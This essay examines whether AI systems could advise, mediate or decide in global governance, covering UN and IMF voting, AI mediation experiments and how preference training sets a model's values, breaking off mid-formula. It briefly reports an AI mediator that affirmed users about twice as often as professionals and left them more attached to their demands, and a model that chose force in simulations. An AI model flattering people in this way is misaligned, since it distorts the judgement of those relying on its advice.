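# AI in global governance decisions, and whose values it would carry

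## What it means for an AI system to take part in global decisions

Global governance is the set of treaties, institutions and practices through which states and other actors decide shared matters without a world government. It covers war and peace, trade, loans to countries in crisis and the distribution of money for climate damage. Diplomats and officials do most of this work by bargaining, voting and delegating particular tasks to international bodies. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that does work that would otherwise require human judgement, has started to play a small part. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) reports that the International Chamber of Commerce has launched an AI system that advises its members on negotiating trade agreements and contracts.

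Some people would go much further and give AI systems a part in the decisions themselves, hoping that a machine would be fairer than governments that each favor their own people. How reasonable that hope is depends heavily on what job the machine would have and what it would join or replace.

### How states decide now

A treaty generally binds only the states that consent to it. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a "party" as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. The legal commentary *Article 34* bases the rule that other states are not bound on the sovereignty and independence of states. Negotiators who want a reluctant country to join must therefore offer terms it will accept, which gives that country a strong bargaining position.

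Each of the 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter of 1945, important questions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly controls the UN's budget and sets each member's share of the cost, but it can only make recommendations on disputes between states.

The Security Council can do more, since its decisions bind every member state and it may order economic sanctions or military action. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the Assembly elects for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes and the agreement of all five permanent members, so any one of them can defeat a proposal that the other fourteen members support. The same five must also ratify any amendment to the Charter,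 so nobody can abolish the veto without their consent. The enlargement of 1965 added four elected seats and no permanent ones.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments, weights its votes. The IMF itself draws the contrast with the Assembly: its founders designed its voting to reflect each member's position in the world economy. Every member has the same number of basic votes, which the IMF fixes at 5.502 percent of the total for all members together. The remaining votes follow the members' quotas, the sums they commit to the Fund. With the IMF's present 191 members, a country that holds a fraction *q* of all quotas has a voting share of roughly

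0.05502 / 191 + 0.94498 × *q*

The first term, which is the same for every member, is about 0.03 percent of the total vote. The United States has held about 16.5 percent since 2016, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*. Some decisions, including changes to the quotas and sales of gold (IMF, 2016), need an 85 percent majority, so the United States can block them alone.

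Voting share is an imperfect guide to power, however. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reviews earlier work by Leech, who found that the United States has much more power than its share of the votes suggests. Power here means, roughly, how often a member's vote would turn a defeat into a victory. Leech's index for the United States falls steeply as the required majority rises, because its large vote helps less when it needs nearly everyone else's support. Under an 85 percent rule, the United States can easily block a decision but has difficulty passing one.

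These weights are also slow to change. China's economy grew from 3.6 percent of world output in 2000 to 17.7 percent in 2024, yet its voting share falls further short of its economic share than any other member's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). IMF members approved a further increase in quotas in 2023, but the US Congress had not yet approved it by April 2026, according to Reuters's *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). The increase would leave the US share unchanged.

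States can also let judges decide. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has 15 judges and hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. States can accept it through an agreement about a single case, a clause in a treaty (over 300 treaties have one), or a standing declaration that applies to other states that have made the same declaration. The Court's judgments bind the parties and can't be appealed. But states can withdraw a standing declaration. The United States made one in 1946 and withdrew it in 1985, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*. And if the losing state ignores a judgment, the winner can turn to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any measure.

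Global institutions share no single standard against which to judge an AI system. The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote, the IMF allocates votes mostly by financial contribution, and the Security Council gives five countries a veto that no number of others can override. None of them allocates votes by population, so in the General Assembly a state of ten thousand inhabitants has the same vote as a state of more than a billion. Someone who thinks an AI system would be fairer than the present arrangements has to say which one they mean.

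### Governance by AI and governance of AI

Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, distinguish two meanings of "AI governance." Governance of AI means rules for the technology, such as the European Union's AI Act. The UN has worked on governance of AI for over a decade. In an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation dates its discussions to a 2013 report on autonomous weapons, and lists a 2021 ethical framework from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, among the later results. Governance by AI means that institutions use AI systems in governing. A welfare office that screens claims with an algorithm governs by AI, or at least with its help.

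Within governance by AI, Erman and Furendal distinguish decisions that a machine supports, where a human still formally makes the choice, from decisions that humans hand over to it. They also distinguish two kinds of public body. An authorized entity, such as a parliament, gets the right to set a community's goals directly from citizens. A mandated entity, such as a benefits agency, receives narrower powers from an authorized one.

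The AI systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats this until it has an answer. Developers set the numbers by training the model to predict text from huge collections of writing, then training it further on how to respond. Whoever runs the system adds instructions, which the user often can't see, and the user adds a question. Changing the training, the instructions or the question can change the answer. The answer can also vary by chance, because the program commonly picks among the likely fragments with some randomness. Developers also connect models to tools for searching records, running calculations and sending messages.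 "What the AI would decide" therefore has a definite meaning only once someone specifies the model and the instructions.

### Five roles and one fund

An AI system might, for example, help decide which developing countries' requests for climate money to fund and which to turn down. Governments set up the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage under the UN climate treaties to help these countries deal with harm from climate change. In July 2026 it had USD 474 million available against requests for USD 2.8 billion, according to *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026). That month its board raised the first round of grants from USD 250 million to 342 million, which the consultancy ECO Ltd puts at about 12 percent of the sum requested, enough for some 20 to 22 projects. The older Adaptation Fund (2026) has a similar shortfall, having approved about USD 134 million in April 2026 after receiving proposals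 worth 1.33 billion.

An AI system could take part in that choice in five roles, listed from least to most authority: analyst, adviser, mediator, decider within a mandate, and general authority.

As an analyst, the system would supply facts without making recommendations, and the board would do all the weighing. The system could read every request, check the damage estimates against weather records, and flag two applications that claim for the same flood. Even this role carries some influence, because a board that receives losses in dollars, with no count of the dead or displaced, will tend to focus on financial losses. Srivastava and Bullock, who follow the political theorist Steven Lukes, treat control over what comes up for decision as a second face of power, less visible than the power to decide.

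An adviser would also propose which 21 projects to fund, how much to give each, and why. The board could refuse, but how free it is to do so in practice depends on whether its members have the time and knowledge to disagree. The July meeting lasted three days, and a board with so little time may find it easier to adopt a finished list than to draw up another.

A mediator deals with the parties themselves. The International Court of Justice's *Handbook* (2019) distinguishes mediation, which helps the parties to resolve their own dispute, from arbitration, in which they submit it to an impartial third party whose decision binds them. Mediation could have helped the board of the loss and damage fund in April 2025, when it met in Barbados to settle which countries would be eligible and how much to allocate. Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year* recounts that the board had no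 consensus on the day before the meeting was due to end, and that a board member named Thompson told colleagues they would stay locked in the room until they decided. They had a deal the next day. An AI mediator could ask each delegation in private what it most needed, search for a package that all could accept, and draft the text. It could impose nothing, but its role ranks above the adviser's because it would hold confidences that the parties do not share with one another and would often choose which compromise to put forward first.

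A decider within a mandate makes the award itself, inside limits that humans have set. The board would fix the total, the eligible countries, the criteria and the largest permitted grant, and the system would choose among the applications. People already hold mandates like this. According to SLYCAN Trust's *Key Outcomes of the 8th meeting of the Board*, the board gave the fund's executive director authority to decide requests for help with preparing applications, with USD 7.5 million a year to spend and a cap of USD 250,000 per country. The IMF works similarly on a larger scale, as its governors normally meet once a year and leave daily business to its 25 executive directors. The fund's board itself works under the guidance of the climate treaties' conferences, so an AI decider would add one more level to an existing chain of delegation. Formal authority may not be enough to get the money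 paid, though. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) reports that by July 2026 friction over the World Bank's role as the fund's interim trustee had stalled the director's scheme. An AI decider would depend on the same trustees and officials to carry out its awards.

A system with general authority would not be limited to a list of permitted choices. It would decide how large the fund should be, which countries pay into it, and whether climate damage should get the money ahead of vaccines or debt relief. Schalatek (2026), in *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage*, warns that the start-up phase may use up most of the fund's resources, while the first formal replenishment cannot begin before 2027. A system with a limited mandate would have to ration what is left, whereas one with general authority could order states to pay more. No existing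 institution has such power over states on every subject, and even the Security Council's binding decisions must concern peace and security.

Erman and Furendal think an AI system could perhaps become a mandated entity, but they reject the idea of it as an authorized one. Their objection concerns legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions, and applies however good the system's decisions are.

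### Three senses of impartiality

Much of the appeal of using a machine in any of these roles is the expectation that it would be impartial. Being impartial can mean having no stake in the outcome, giving equal weight to everyone's claims, or applying the same procedure to every party, and a machine could have one of these properties without the others.

International institutions already try to keep decision-makers free of a stake, apply the same procedure to everyone, and give parties equal weight, with mixed success. To keep UN staff free of a stake, the Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government. It also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement. The duty to abstain does not extend to votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto enforcement measures against itself. One advance of the Permanent Court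 of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, was that its rules were in place before any case began and applied to every party. One vote per state is a form of equal weight, at least if states are what should count.

An invented example shows how a system can have some of these properties and lack another. Suppose the climate fund has USD 22 million to divide between two island states hit by a storm. The first lost USD 400 million, mostly in hotels and roads, and 20,000 people were driven from their homes. The second lost USD 40 million, and 200,000 people were driven from theirs. An AI system that divides the money in proportion to financial loss will award USD 20 million to the first state and USD 2 million to the second. The system gains nothing either way and applies the same formula to both states, yet it awards USD 1,000 per displaced person in the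 first and USD 10 in the second. If the formula counts displaced people instead, the first state receives USD 2 million and the second USD 20 million.

Other combinations are also possible. A board member from the second state would have a great deal to gain but might still count every person equally. A system could deliberately treat applicants differently to try to give people equal weight, for example by giving a small ministry more help with its paperwork than a large one. A language model with no stake could still give people unequal weight and treat applicants differently. If its training text covered one country's disasters much more fully than another's, it might rate the first country's claims more highly and ask only the second for further proof.

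The people who build and run an AI system may have a stake in its decisions, even though the system itself owns no coastline and faces no election. Srivastava and Bullock point out that the best models need data, computing power and skilled people on a scale that favours the largest technology firms. Some of those firms' home governments would be among those that a climate fund asks for money.

States have faced this difficulty before, with human judges. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal ordered the United Kingdom to compensate the United States for breaches of neutrality during the American Civil War, and the British paid. The two governments had agreed on rules beforehand, and three of the five arbitrators came from countries outside the dispute. In 1907 the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany proposed a permanent court, but the plan failed largely because states could not agree on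 how to choose the judges. They did not settle on a method until 1920, when they decided that the Council and the Assembly of the League of Nations, the UN's forerunner, would vote separately to elect the judges, and that the bench would represent the world's main legal systems.

Any proposal to give an AI system a part in global decisions raises two questions. The first is whether the system could decide more fairly than the institutions states have now. The second is whose standard of fairness it would apply, since somebody has to choose its training and write its instructions.

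## What an impartial adviser or mediator could add

People who expect an AI system to be fairer than governments usually have several advantages in mind. The system has no career to protect and no country of its own. It could give a delegation of three people the analysis that a delegation of sixty gets from its ministry. It could treat similar cases the same way, and it could find agreements that every side prefers to those they would reach without help. The parties could also tell it in confidence things they would never tell one another.

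These claims need different evidence, and some have little to do with impartiality. For example, an advocate for one side can be very good at finding deals.

### What each claim would establish

A human official who advises on a grant or a ceasefire often wants something besides a good outcome, such as a better post or approval in the capital. A language model draws no salary and cannot be promoted. This claim to impartiality is the easiest to accept, but a model with no personal stake can still favour one side or one course of action. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, relaying an article in *The Economist*, quotes Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University on simulations in which the model Llama chose to use force in 45 percent of cases, while some other models gave way too readily. Llama had nothing to gain from a war, yet a government that relied on it would have received more aggressive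 advice than one that relied on a more yielding model. Although models have no nationality, researchers have also measured leanings towards particular countries in them.

Impartiality can mean treating like cases alike by applying one procedure to everyone. A spreadsheet does this perfectly, while a language model does it only roughly, since its answer can change with the wording of an application or by chance. But its operators can measure the inconsistency. The staff of a climate fund could submit the same application a hundred times under each of two country names and count how often the model recommends a grant. If it recommends a grant 80 times under one name and 60 under the other, the board knows there is a problem and roughly how large it is. Nobody can run that test on a board member, who would remember the first application. The result holds only for the version of the model that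 the staff tested, and it can't show whether cases should count as alike by their financial losses or by the number of people displaced.

Help for small delegations matters for equal weight because a state can't press its claim if it hasn't had time to read the draft. In an early example from Singapore, foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan revealed in May 2026 that he had built an assistant with open-source software called NanoClaw, according to a Bloomberg column in The Korea Herald. The assistant turns transcripts, speeches and other material into a searchable database. According to the column, such a tool could also draft briefs and combine country reports, work traditionally done by junior diplomats. Ministries with few junior diplomats would seem to benefit most.

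But large states can use the same tools, and whether the gap closes depends on what limits each side. Suppose a small delegation has time to study 10 of 100 draft articles and a large one studies all 100. A tool that lets everyone read ten times as fast closes the gap, because the small delegation can now study all 100 too. If the work is to devise and test counterproposals, where more is nearly always useful, both delegations become ten times as productive and the large one keeps its lead. People also still have to read and consider what the tools produce. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators speed up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and return as the discussion goes on. Better analysis also doesn't give a small state more votes at the IMF or a veto in the Security Council.

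Negotiators hide the least they would accept, because the other side would offer no more than that if it knew. If both sides do this, they can miss a deal that would have suited both. A neutral mediator who hears each side in private can see that a deal exists without revealing either side's limit. Human mediators already do this, and call it caucus mediation. An AI mediator could hold such conversations with 190 delegations at the same time.

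Whether an AI adviser or mediator would be neutral depends on who else can read its conversations. The firm that hosts the model may store them on its servers, where a court or an intelligence service in the firm's home country might obtain them. A leak could reveal the least a state would accept in a negotiation, and the state couldn't undo the disclosure. Asha Hemrajani, a security researcher in Singapore, warns in the same Bloomberg column that these systems are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation.

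### How the Habermas Machine finds a common statement

The best-known test of an AI mediator comes from Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. The system drafts a statement on a political question for a small group of people who never speak to one another, and it tries to find one they will all endorse.

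A group typically has five members. Each has five minutes to write, in private, a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The opinions go to two language models that the team trained for different jobs. The generative model writes perhaps 32 candidate statements that combine the opinions in different ways. The reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each statement. The program then uses these predictions to rank the statements for each member.

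It then treats the rankings as equally weighted ballots. A language model can easily write many near-identical statements, so the voting rule has to keep them from splitting the vote. Suppose three of the five members favour a compromise that exists in three almost identical versions, and the other two favour a different statement. If only first places counted, each version of the compromise could get one vote and the other statement would win with two. The team uses the Schulze method, which prevents near-copies from splitting the vote, so a version of the compromise wins.

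The members now rank a set of these statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the one that comes out on top. The generative model uses the opinions, the critiques and the first statement to write new candidates, and the program runs its simulated election again. Finally the members rank the revised statements and choose between the first winner and the revised one. A round takes about 15 minutes. The simulated election did more than any other part to win people's endorsement, according to the team's follow-up, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

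### What the experiments found

A total of 5,734 UK residents took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, the team recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. These mediators received training and a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. This advantage is modest, especially since the human mediators were amateurs and had no round of critiques.

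Tessler and colleagues summarise the ratings by calling the machine's statements more informative, clear and unbiased, but the detailed results on bias are mixed. A separate panel of 155 raters thought the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion, which is close to having no stake. The panel's ratings showed no statistically clear difference in whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view, and these questions are closer to equal weight.

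The effect on division was stronger. The team measured agreement as the difference between the shares of members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points and an even split scores zero. This score rose by about eight points on average after deliberation. In one of the three main sets of groups, the proportion of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not change in another 75 groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views alone can't explain the result. The effect may not require AI, however. Opinions converged similarly in the rounds that human mediators won, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that caucus mediation itself may be responsible.

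The team also estimated how far each statement leaned towards the majority or the minority by converting the texts into numerical coordinates and comparing them. Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Anyone who wants strict proportionality would consider the rise an error, but people who worry about outvoted groups might welcome it. Members' own views still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

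The machine's equal ballots are only predictions, however. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues point out that a reward model may misread people from under-represented groups or people who write in non-standard English. Suppose it predicts four members' rankings well but does no better than chance with the fifth. The program still counts all five ballots equally, but the fifth member has almost no influence over which statements the group gets back. The team suggests showing people the predictions so they can correct them.

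The team repeated the test in April and May 2023 with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. Agreement rose again. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. This is evidence that the first result did not depend on who signs up for online studies, though the same researchers ran both tests in the same country.

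In a May 2025 reply to the team in *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned why people liked the statements. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* (2025) summarises their argument that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method, and so see it as more objective than it is. The participants did know that an algorithm wrote the statements. Other people may trust such systems too little. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the team's results with a less encouraging survey, in which 1,850 people in Germany judged how useful AI would be for six tasks in deliberation. The respondents did not judge any actual AI output, so the survey measures their expectations of AI mediation, not its quality.

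Other critics object to the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the scholar Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may interfere with people's freedom to reason together. *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, by Palomo Hernández, examines the idea of democracy that the designers built into the machine. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) goes further, arguing that relying on such tools does harm. The Communications of the ACM blog post *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. The developers reply that common ground can include a record of disagreement, for example that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on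 another.

The objection to consensus seems weaker in diplomacy than in a citizens' assembly, because treaty negotiators need a text that every party will accept. The objection about relationships seems stronger, because officials who sign an agreement may have to carry it out together for years, and the Habermas Machine keeps its participants apart.

### Mediation between people who want different things

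Settling a dispute is harder than writing a joint opinion, since each side wants something that the other would have to give up. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play an online seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey. A language model played the buyer. The two had to settle a refund, a hostile review that each had posted about the other, and apologies. Each seller divided 100 points among these matters according to their importance, and could earn a bonus for a good settlement. The averages, together with the buyer's fixed points, were:

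| What the party wants | Buyer | Average seller |
|---|---|---|
| To get a refund (buyer) or avoid one (seller) | 57 | 38.9 |
| Removal of the other side's review | 16 | 30.3 |
| To keep its own review up | 14 | 15.7 |
| An apology | 13 | 15.1 |

These numbers can show how both sides gain from a trade-off. Under a settlement with no refund and no apologies, in which the buyer's review stays up and the seller's comes down, the buyer gets 16 + 14 = 30 points and the seller 38.9. If the seller instead pays a full refund, and the buyer's review comes down while the seller's stays up, the buyer gets 57 points and the seller 30.3 + 15.7 = 46. Both do better, although the seller gives up what they cared about most. Two people who argue only about the refund will probably miss this second settlement.

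The mediators in the experiment could see both sides' points. An AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for untrained human mediators. When the two sides' priorities differed most, disputants with an AI mediator also tended to score more points together than those with a human one, but this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). Sellers' negative emotion, measured on a scale from zero to one, fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them.

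AI mediation did not clearly produce more settlements. Disputants walked away in 47.3 percent of cases with an AI mediator, 54.2 percent with no mediator and 58.0 percent with a human one, but differences of that size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample (p = 0.53). This is a serious gap in the evidence for international mediation, because the worst outcome in many negotiations is no agreement. Even a mediator that reliably found trade-offs would have to choose among deals, since there are usually several that all sides prefer to failure. One rule for choosing is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, but other rules favour different parties.

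Real mediators also have to find out what the parties want. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) compared an AI system with professional mediators at preparing people for a negotiation. Thirty-eight students each played a roommate in a dispute over chores, quiet hours and guests, and spoke privately with either the AI system or a professional for eight to ten minutes. The AI system inferred their preferences with 36 percent less error than the professionals did. This supports the claim that a machine could infer private information well, at least for simple preferences that the speaker has no reason to hide.

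But the system agreed with the students too readily. It affirmed what they said in 36.6 percent of its messages, about twice the rate of the professionals. Students who spoke to the system then rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important on a five-point scale, while those who spoke to a person rated them 0.36 points less important. If every delegation used such a system, they might all arrive at the talks more attached to their demands. Bergen and Kraus then instructed the system to challenge vague answers, which cut the rate of affirmation to 16.8 percent.

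Negotiators each hold some of the information the group needs, and a mediator may have to draw it out. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with groups in which each member held different facts about several candidates. An AI facilitator that addressed the whole group did best at bringing out the facts about the strongest candidate. In half of its groups, two or three participants ended up with all of that candidate's exceptional attributes. But members did not share significantly more of these facts under this facilitator than under one that worked with individuals, so the case for addressing the whole group is still tentative.

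Cultural differences are a particular problem for any mediator between states. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tests current models on conversations between people from different countries, such as two neighbours from Cyprus and Singapore who disagree about what a good neighbour is. The models identified when to step in less than 33 percent of the time, partly because they relied on where a remark came in the conversation. They also did badly at choosing how to step in. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019), was more encouraging. Pairs of participants from opposite sides of a political conflict found an automated mediator as fair as a human expert, though slightly less trustworthy.

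### From fellow citizens to rival states

The people in these experiments lose nothing by endorsing a statement about the voting age, whereas a government that agrees to close its coal mines or withdraw its troops has to bear the consequences. The government therefore has reasons to behave differently, including in what it tells the mediator.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere answers. Suppose an upstream state would release water for any payment above USD 40 million a year, and a downstream state would pay up to USD 100 million. A mediator asks each for its limit in private and proposes the midpoint. If both answer honestly, the price is 70 million. If the upstream state claims that it needs 80 million and the other stays honest, the price rises to 90 million, so the upstream state gains 20 million a year by lying. The downstream state can lie for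 the same reason and claim that it can pay only 60 million. If both lie, the mediator reports that no deal is possible, although any price between 40 and 100 million would have benefited both. A neutral and perfectly discreet machine would make the same mistake as a human mediator, because the parties gave it false limits.

A delegate's change of mind also matters less than a citizen's. Participants in the UK experiments reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1 percent of rounds. A diplomat whose view shifts like this still has to persuade a government that took no part in the exercise, and may get new instructions.

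The Habermas Machine gives each participant one ballot, so it can select a text that only four of five members like. Among states, the fifth may control the river, and the text is useless without its consent. Sometimes the states' interests are also directly opposed. If the upstream state needed at least 100 million and the other could pay only 40, a mediator could bridge the gap only by bringing in other issues or outside money.

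The developers treat negotiations between states as one of their more speculative applications. They think the parties would first have to agree to use AI, and might use it only for an opening phase and leave the higher-stakes details to existing methods.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest test so far, which took place during a war, from April to July 2024. More than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from civil society answered questions on Remesh, a platform for large online discussions, and voted on some of one another's answers. Software estimated how they would have voted on the rest. The team then looked for answers with support on all sides, a language model condensed these into short statements, and all the participants voted on the results.

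One of the team's measures takes the lowest level of agreement in any group:

score of a statement = min(share agreeing in group 1, share agreeing in group 2, share agreeing in group 3)

A statement supported by 95, 92 and 60 percent of the three groups scores 60, the lowest of the three figures. This gives each group equal influence however many of its members take part, which mattered because the organisers expected unequal numbers. It also makes the results depend heavily on how the groups are defined. The organisers counted Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third group, alongside Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, so that neither of the others would speak for them. They first held a separate dialogue with each group, and asked Israeli Jews to begin because of the imbalance of power. In doing so, they treated the groups differently to give people more equal influence.

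Each published joint statement had at least 84 percent agreement on each side. Five were demands to world leaders, with at least 90 percent agreement, and all sides ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. This is impressive given the circumstances, but the participants had all chosen to work for peace, and the team warns against treating them as representative. Several of the demands are also for things outsiders would provide, such as a fund or a coalition to help rebuild Gaza, and it's easier to agree on what others should do than on what one's own side should give up. The team calls the work a case study, not research, and the lead author works for Remesh, so an independent evaluation would be valuable.

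*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) uses survey answers from Israelis and Palestinians to look for peace terms that people on both sides could accept. It considers eight possible clauses, including a settlement freeze, a Palestinian state and Jerusalem as a joint capital. Each clause either changes the present situation or leaves it as it is, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible packages. A government could use such a search to find options it had overlooked, though it would still have to judge whether it could survive politically after signing one.

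The same work also tests using language models to answer survey questions in place of people. That would be cheap and would avoid asking anyone a dangerous question, but simulated parties may agree too readily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's answer. In matched comparisons, the AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by about 34 or 44 percentage points depending on the kind of model. A border dispute is very different from a logic puzzle, and people have even more reason to hold out over a border. A simulator with the same tendency would predict agreements that the real parties would refuse.

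### Tools for one side and tools for everyone

Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, but diplomats have so far used AI mostly for analysis and advice. The US State Department uses it to translate documents and summarise information, according to the Bloomberg column in The Korea Herald. Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, uses an AI assistant that draws particularly on his own past statements. He keeps responsibility himself, saying, "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability." Like a government's own lawyer, neither tool needs to be impartial.

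In November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's envoy in talks with the United States over the war in Ukraine, described this kind of use. According to the Romanian news site Gândul, which cites the Russian state agency TASS, he said a negotiator can ask an AI system what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then ask how the draft could better reflect Russia's position and make stronger arguments for its concerns. UNIAN, citing the Telegram channel Astra, reports that he spoke at the AI Journey 2026 conference and did not name the models. UNIAN presents the method as his own practice, but Gândul notes that he spoke in general terms and did not say whether he had used AI in the talks with the United States.

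An assistant that does what Dmitriev described is working as intended. It may also be impartial in one sense, if it would equally help a Ukrainian negotiator strengthen Ukraine's position. The draft would still favour whoever asked for it, and this can matter a great deal because later talks often start from a draft. The year before Dmitriev spoke, a 28-point American peace plan for Ukraine drew strong reactions from European and Ukrainian leaders, who saw it as favourable to Moscow. Gândul cites a Reuters report that the plan was based on a document written by Russians. These accounts do not link AI to that document, but the episode shows why a negotiator would want help with a first draft.

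A tool can take account of every side's interests and still serve only one. In April 2025 UNIAN described Strategic Headwinds, a simulator from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, meant to support Western diplomats in talks over Ukraine. Its developers drew on experts, media analysis and an archive of 374 peace agreements. A user enters their priorities, and the simulator drafts an agreement and estimates how acceptable its terms would be to the main parties. Western diplomats would use its estimates of what Russia might accept to get a better deal for the West.

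Helping one side can also benefit the other. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one participant in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested messages. The other participant then rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak. Neither changed their views on policy. But that assistant was meant to improve the conversation, whereas Dmitriev was describing a way to get better terms.

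The United Nations used AI in a role closer to a mediator's in late 2020, when it consulted thousands of Libyans through the AI platform Remesh during the peace process that followed years of civil war. According to the Bloomberg column, the platform reached people whom traditional consultations might have missed, because it worked on basic mobile phones and in local dialects. Konya and colleagues report that Stephanie Williams, who led the UN's effort, used these dialogues during the ceasefire negotiations. They also report that the UN has now held more than 60 in total, in countries including Yemen, Iraq and Haiti. The software gathered and analysed opinions, and UN staff decided what to ask and what to do with the answers. How much the consultation affected the terms of the ceasefire is unclear.

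Even if an AI tool has a neutral owner, the parties it serves have to agree on the model and its instructions, and each needs some way to check that the others have not influenced the result. In the Israeli and Palestinian project, for example, representatives of each side reviewed the questions before anyone else saw them, then the statements the language model had written, and finally the results. The last vote used no AI, so participants who distrusted the software could still trust the count. United Nations University's *Artificial intelligence and deliberation* recommends another safeguard, a log of the system's decisions that independent auditors could examine regularly.

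Even with a shared mediator, each delegation would still have a private assistant. Those assistants could write the opinions and critiques submitted to the mediator and look for exaggerations that shift its proposals. In their follow-up on the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues warn that some participants may learn to manipulate the result through repeated use. A delegation whose assistant can rehearse against a copy of the mediator would probably learn faster than one whose assistant can't.

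## How an AI system gets its values and who chooses them

Suppose the Security Council has banned most trade with a country whose army attacked a neighbour. The country asks for an exemption to import chlorine, which makes drinking water safe but can also serve as a weapon. The committee that handles exemptions asks an AI adviser whether granting the request would be just. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how many people drink untreated water and how much chlorine the army took from earlier shipments. But two advisers who agreed on every fact could still disagree if one gave more weight to the people who need the water and the other to the people the army might attack.

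A language model gets those weights indirectly, from the people who wrote its training text, the people who rated its early answers, the developer's staff who drafted its principles, the operator who gives it instructions and the official who words the question. Most of them will never have heard of the exemption.

### Training text and human ratings

A model's training text might contain 1,000 passages about these sanctions, with 800 describing them as pressure on an aggressor and 200 as punishment of ordinary people. A model that only reproduced those frequencies would take the first view four times as often as the second. The proportions might be reversed in text written in the sanctioned country's language, so the answer could depend on the language of the question. Later training makes real models less simple, but they still start from what people happened to write.

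The developer's staff decide which websites, books and languages to include in the training data and what to filter out. They can only choose from texts that exist, so a small country with few newspapers online will have little text in any collection. Outsiders usually learn little about these choices. European Union law requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary won't show how training shaped a model's answers about a particular embargo. Some developers disclose much more, such as the Swiss institutions that released the model Apertus in September 2025 and opened its training data and methods to inspection.

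The developer then trains the model on people's judgements of its answers. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, describe this as the main way of fitting models to human values. Each item in the data has a user's query and two responses, one of which people preferred. A program gives each response a score *r*, and the usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is

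1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 70 percent of raters prefer an answer that supports the chlorine exemption and 30 percent prefer one that opposes it, the supporting answer scores about 0.85 higher. The developer now trains the model to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before, the standard method aims for odds of

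(0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

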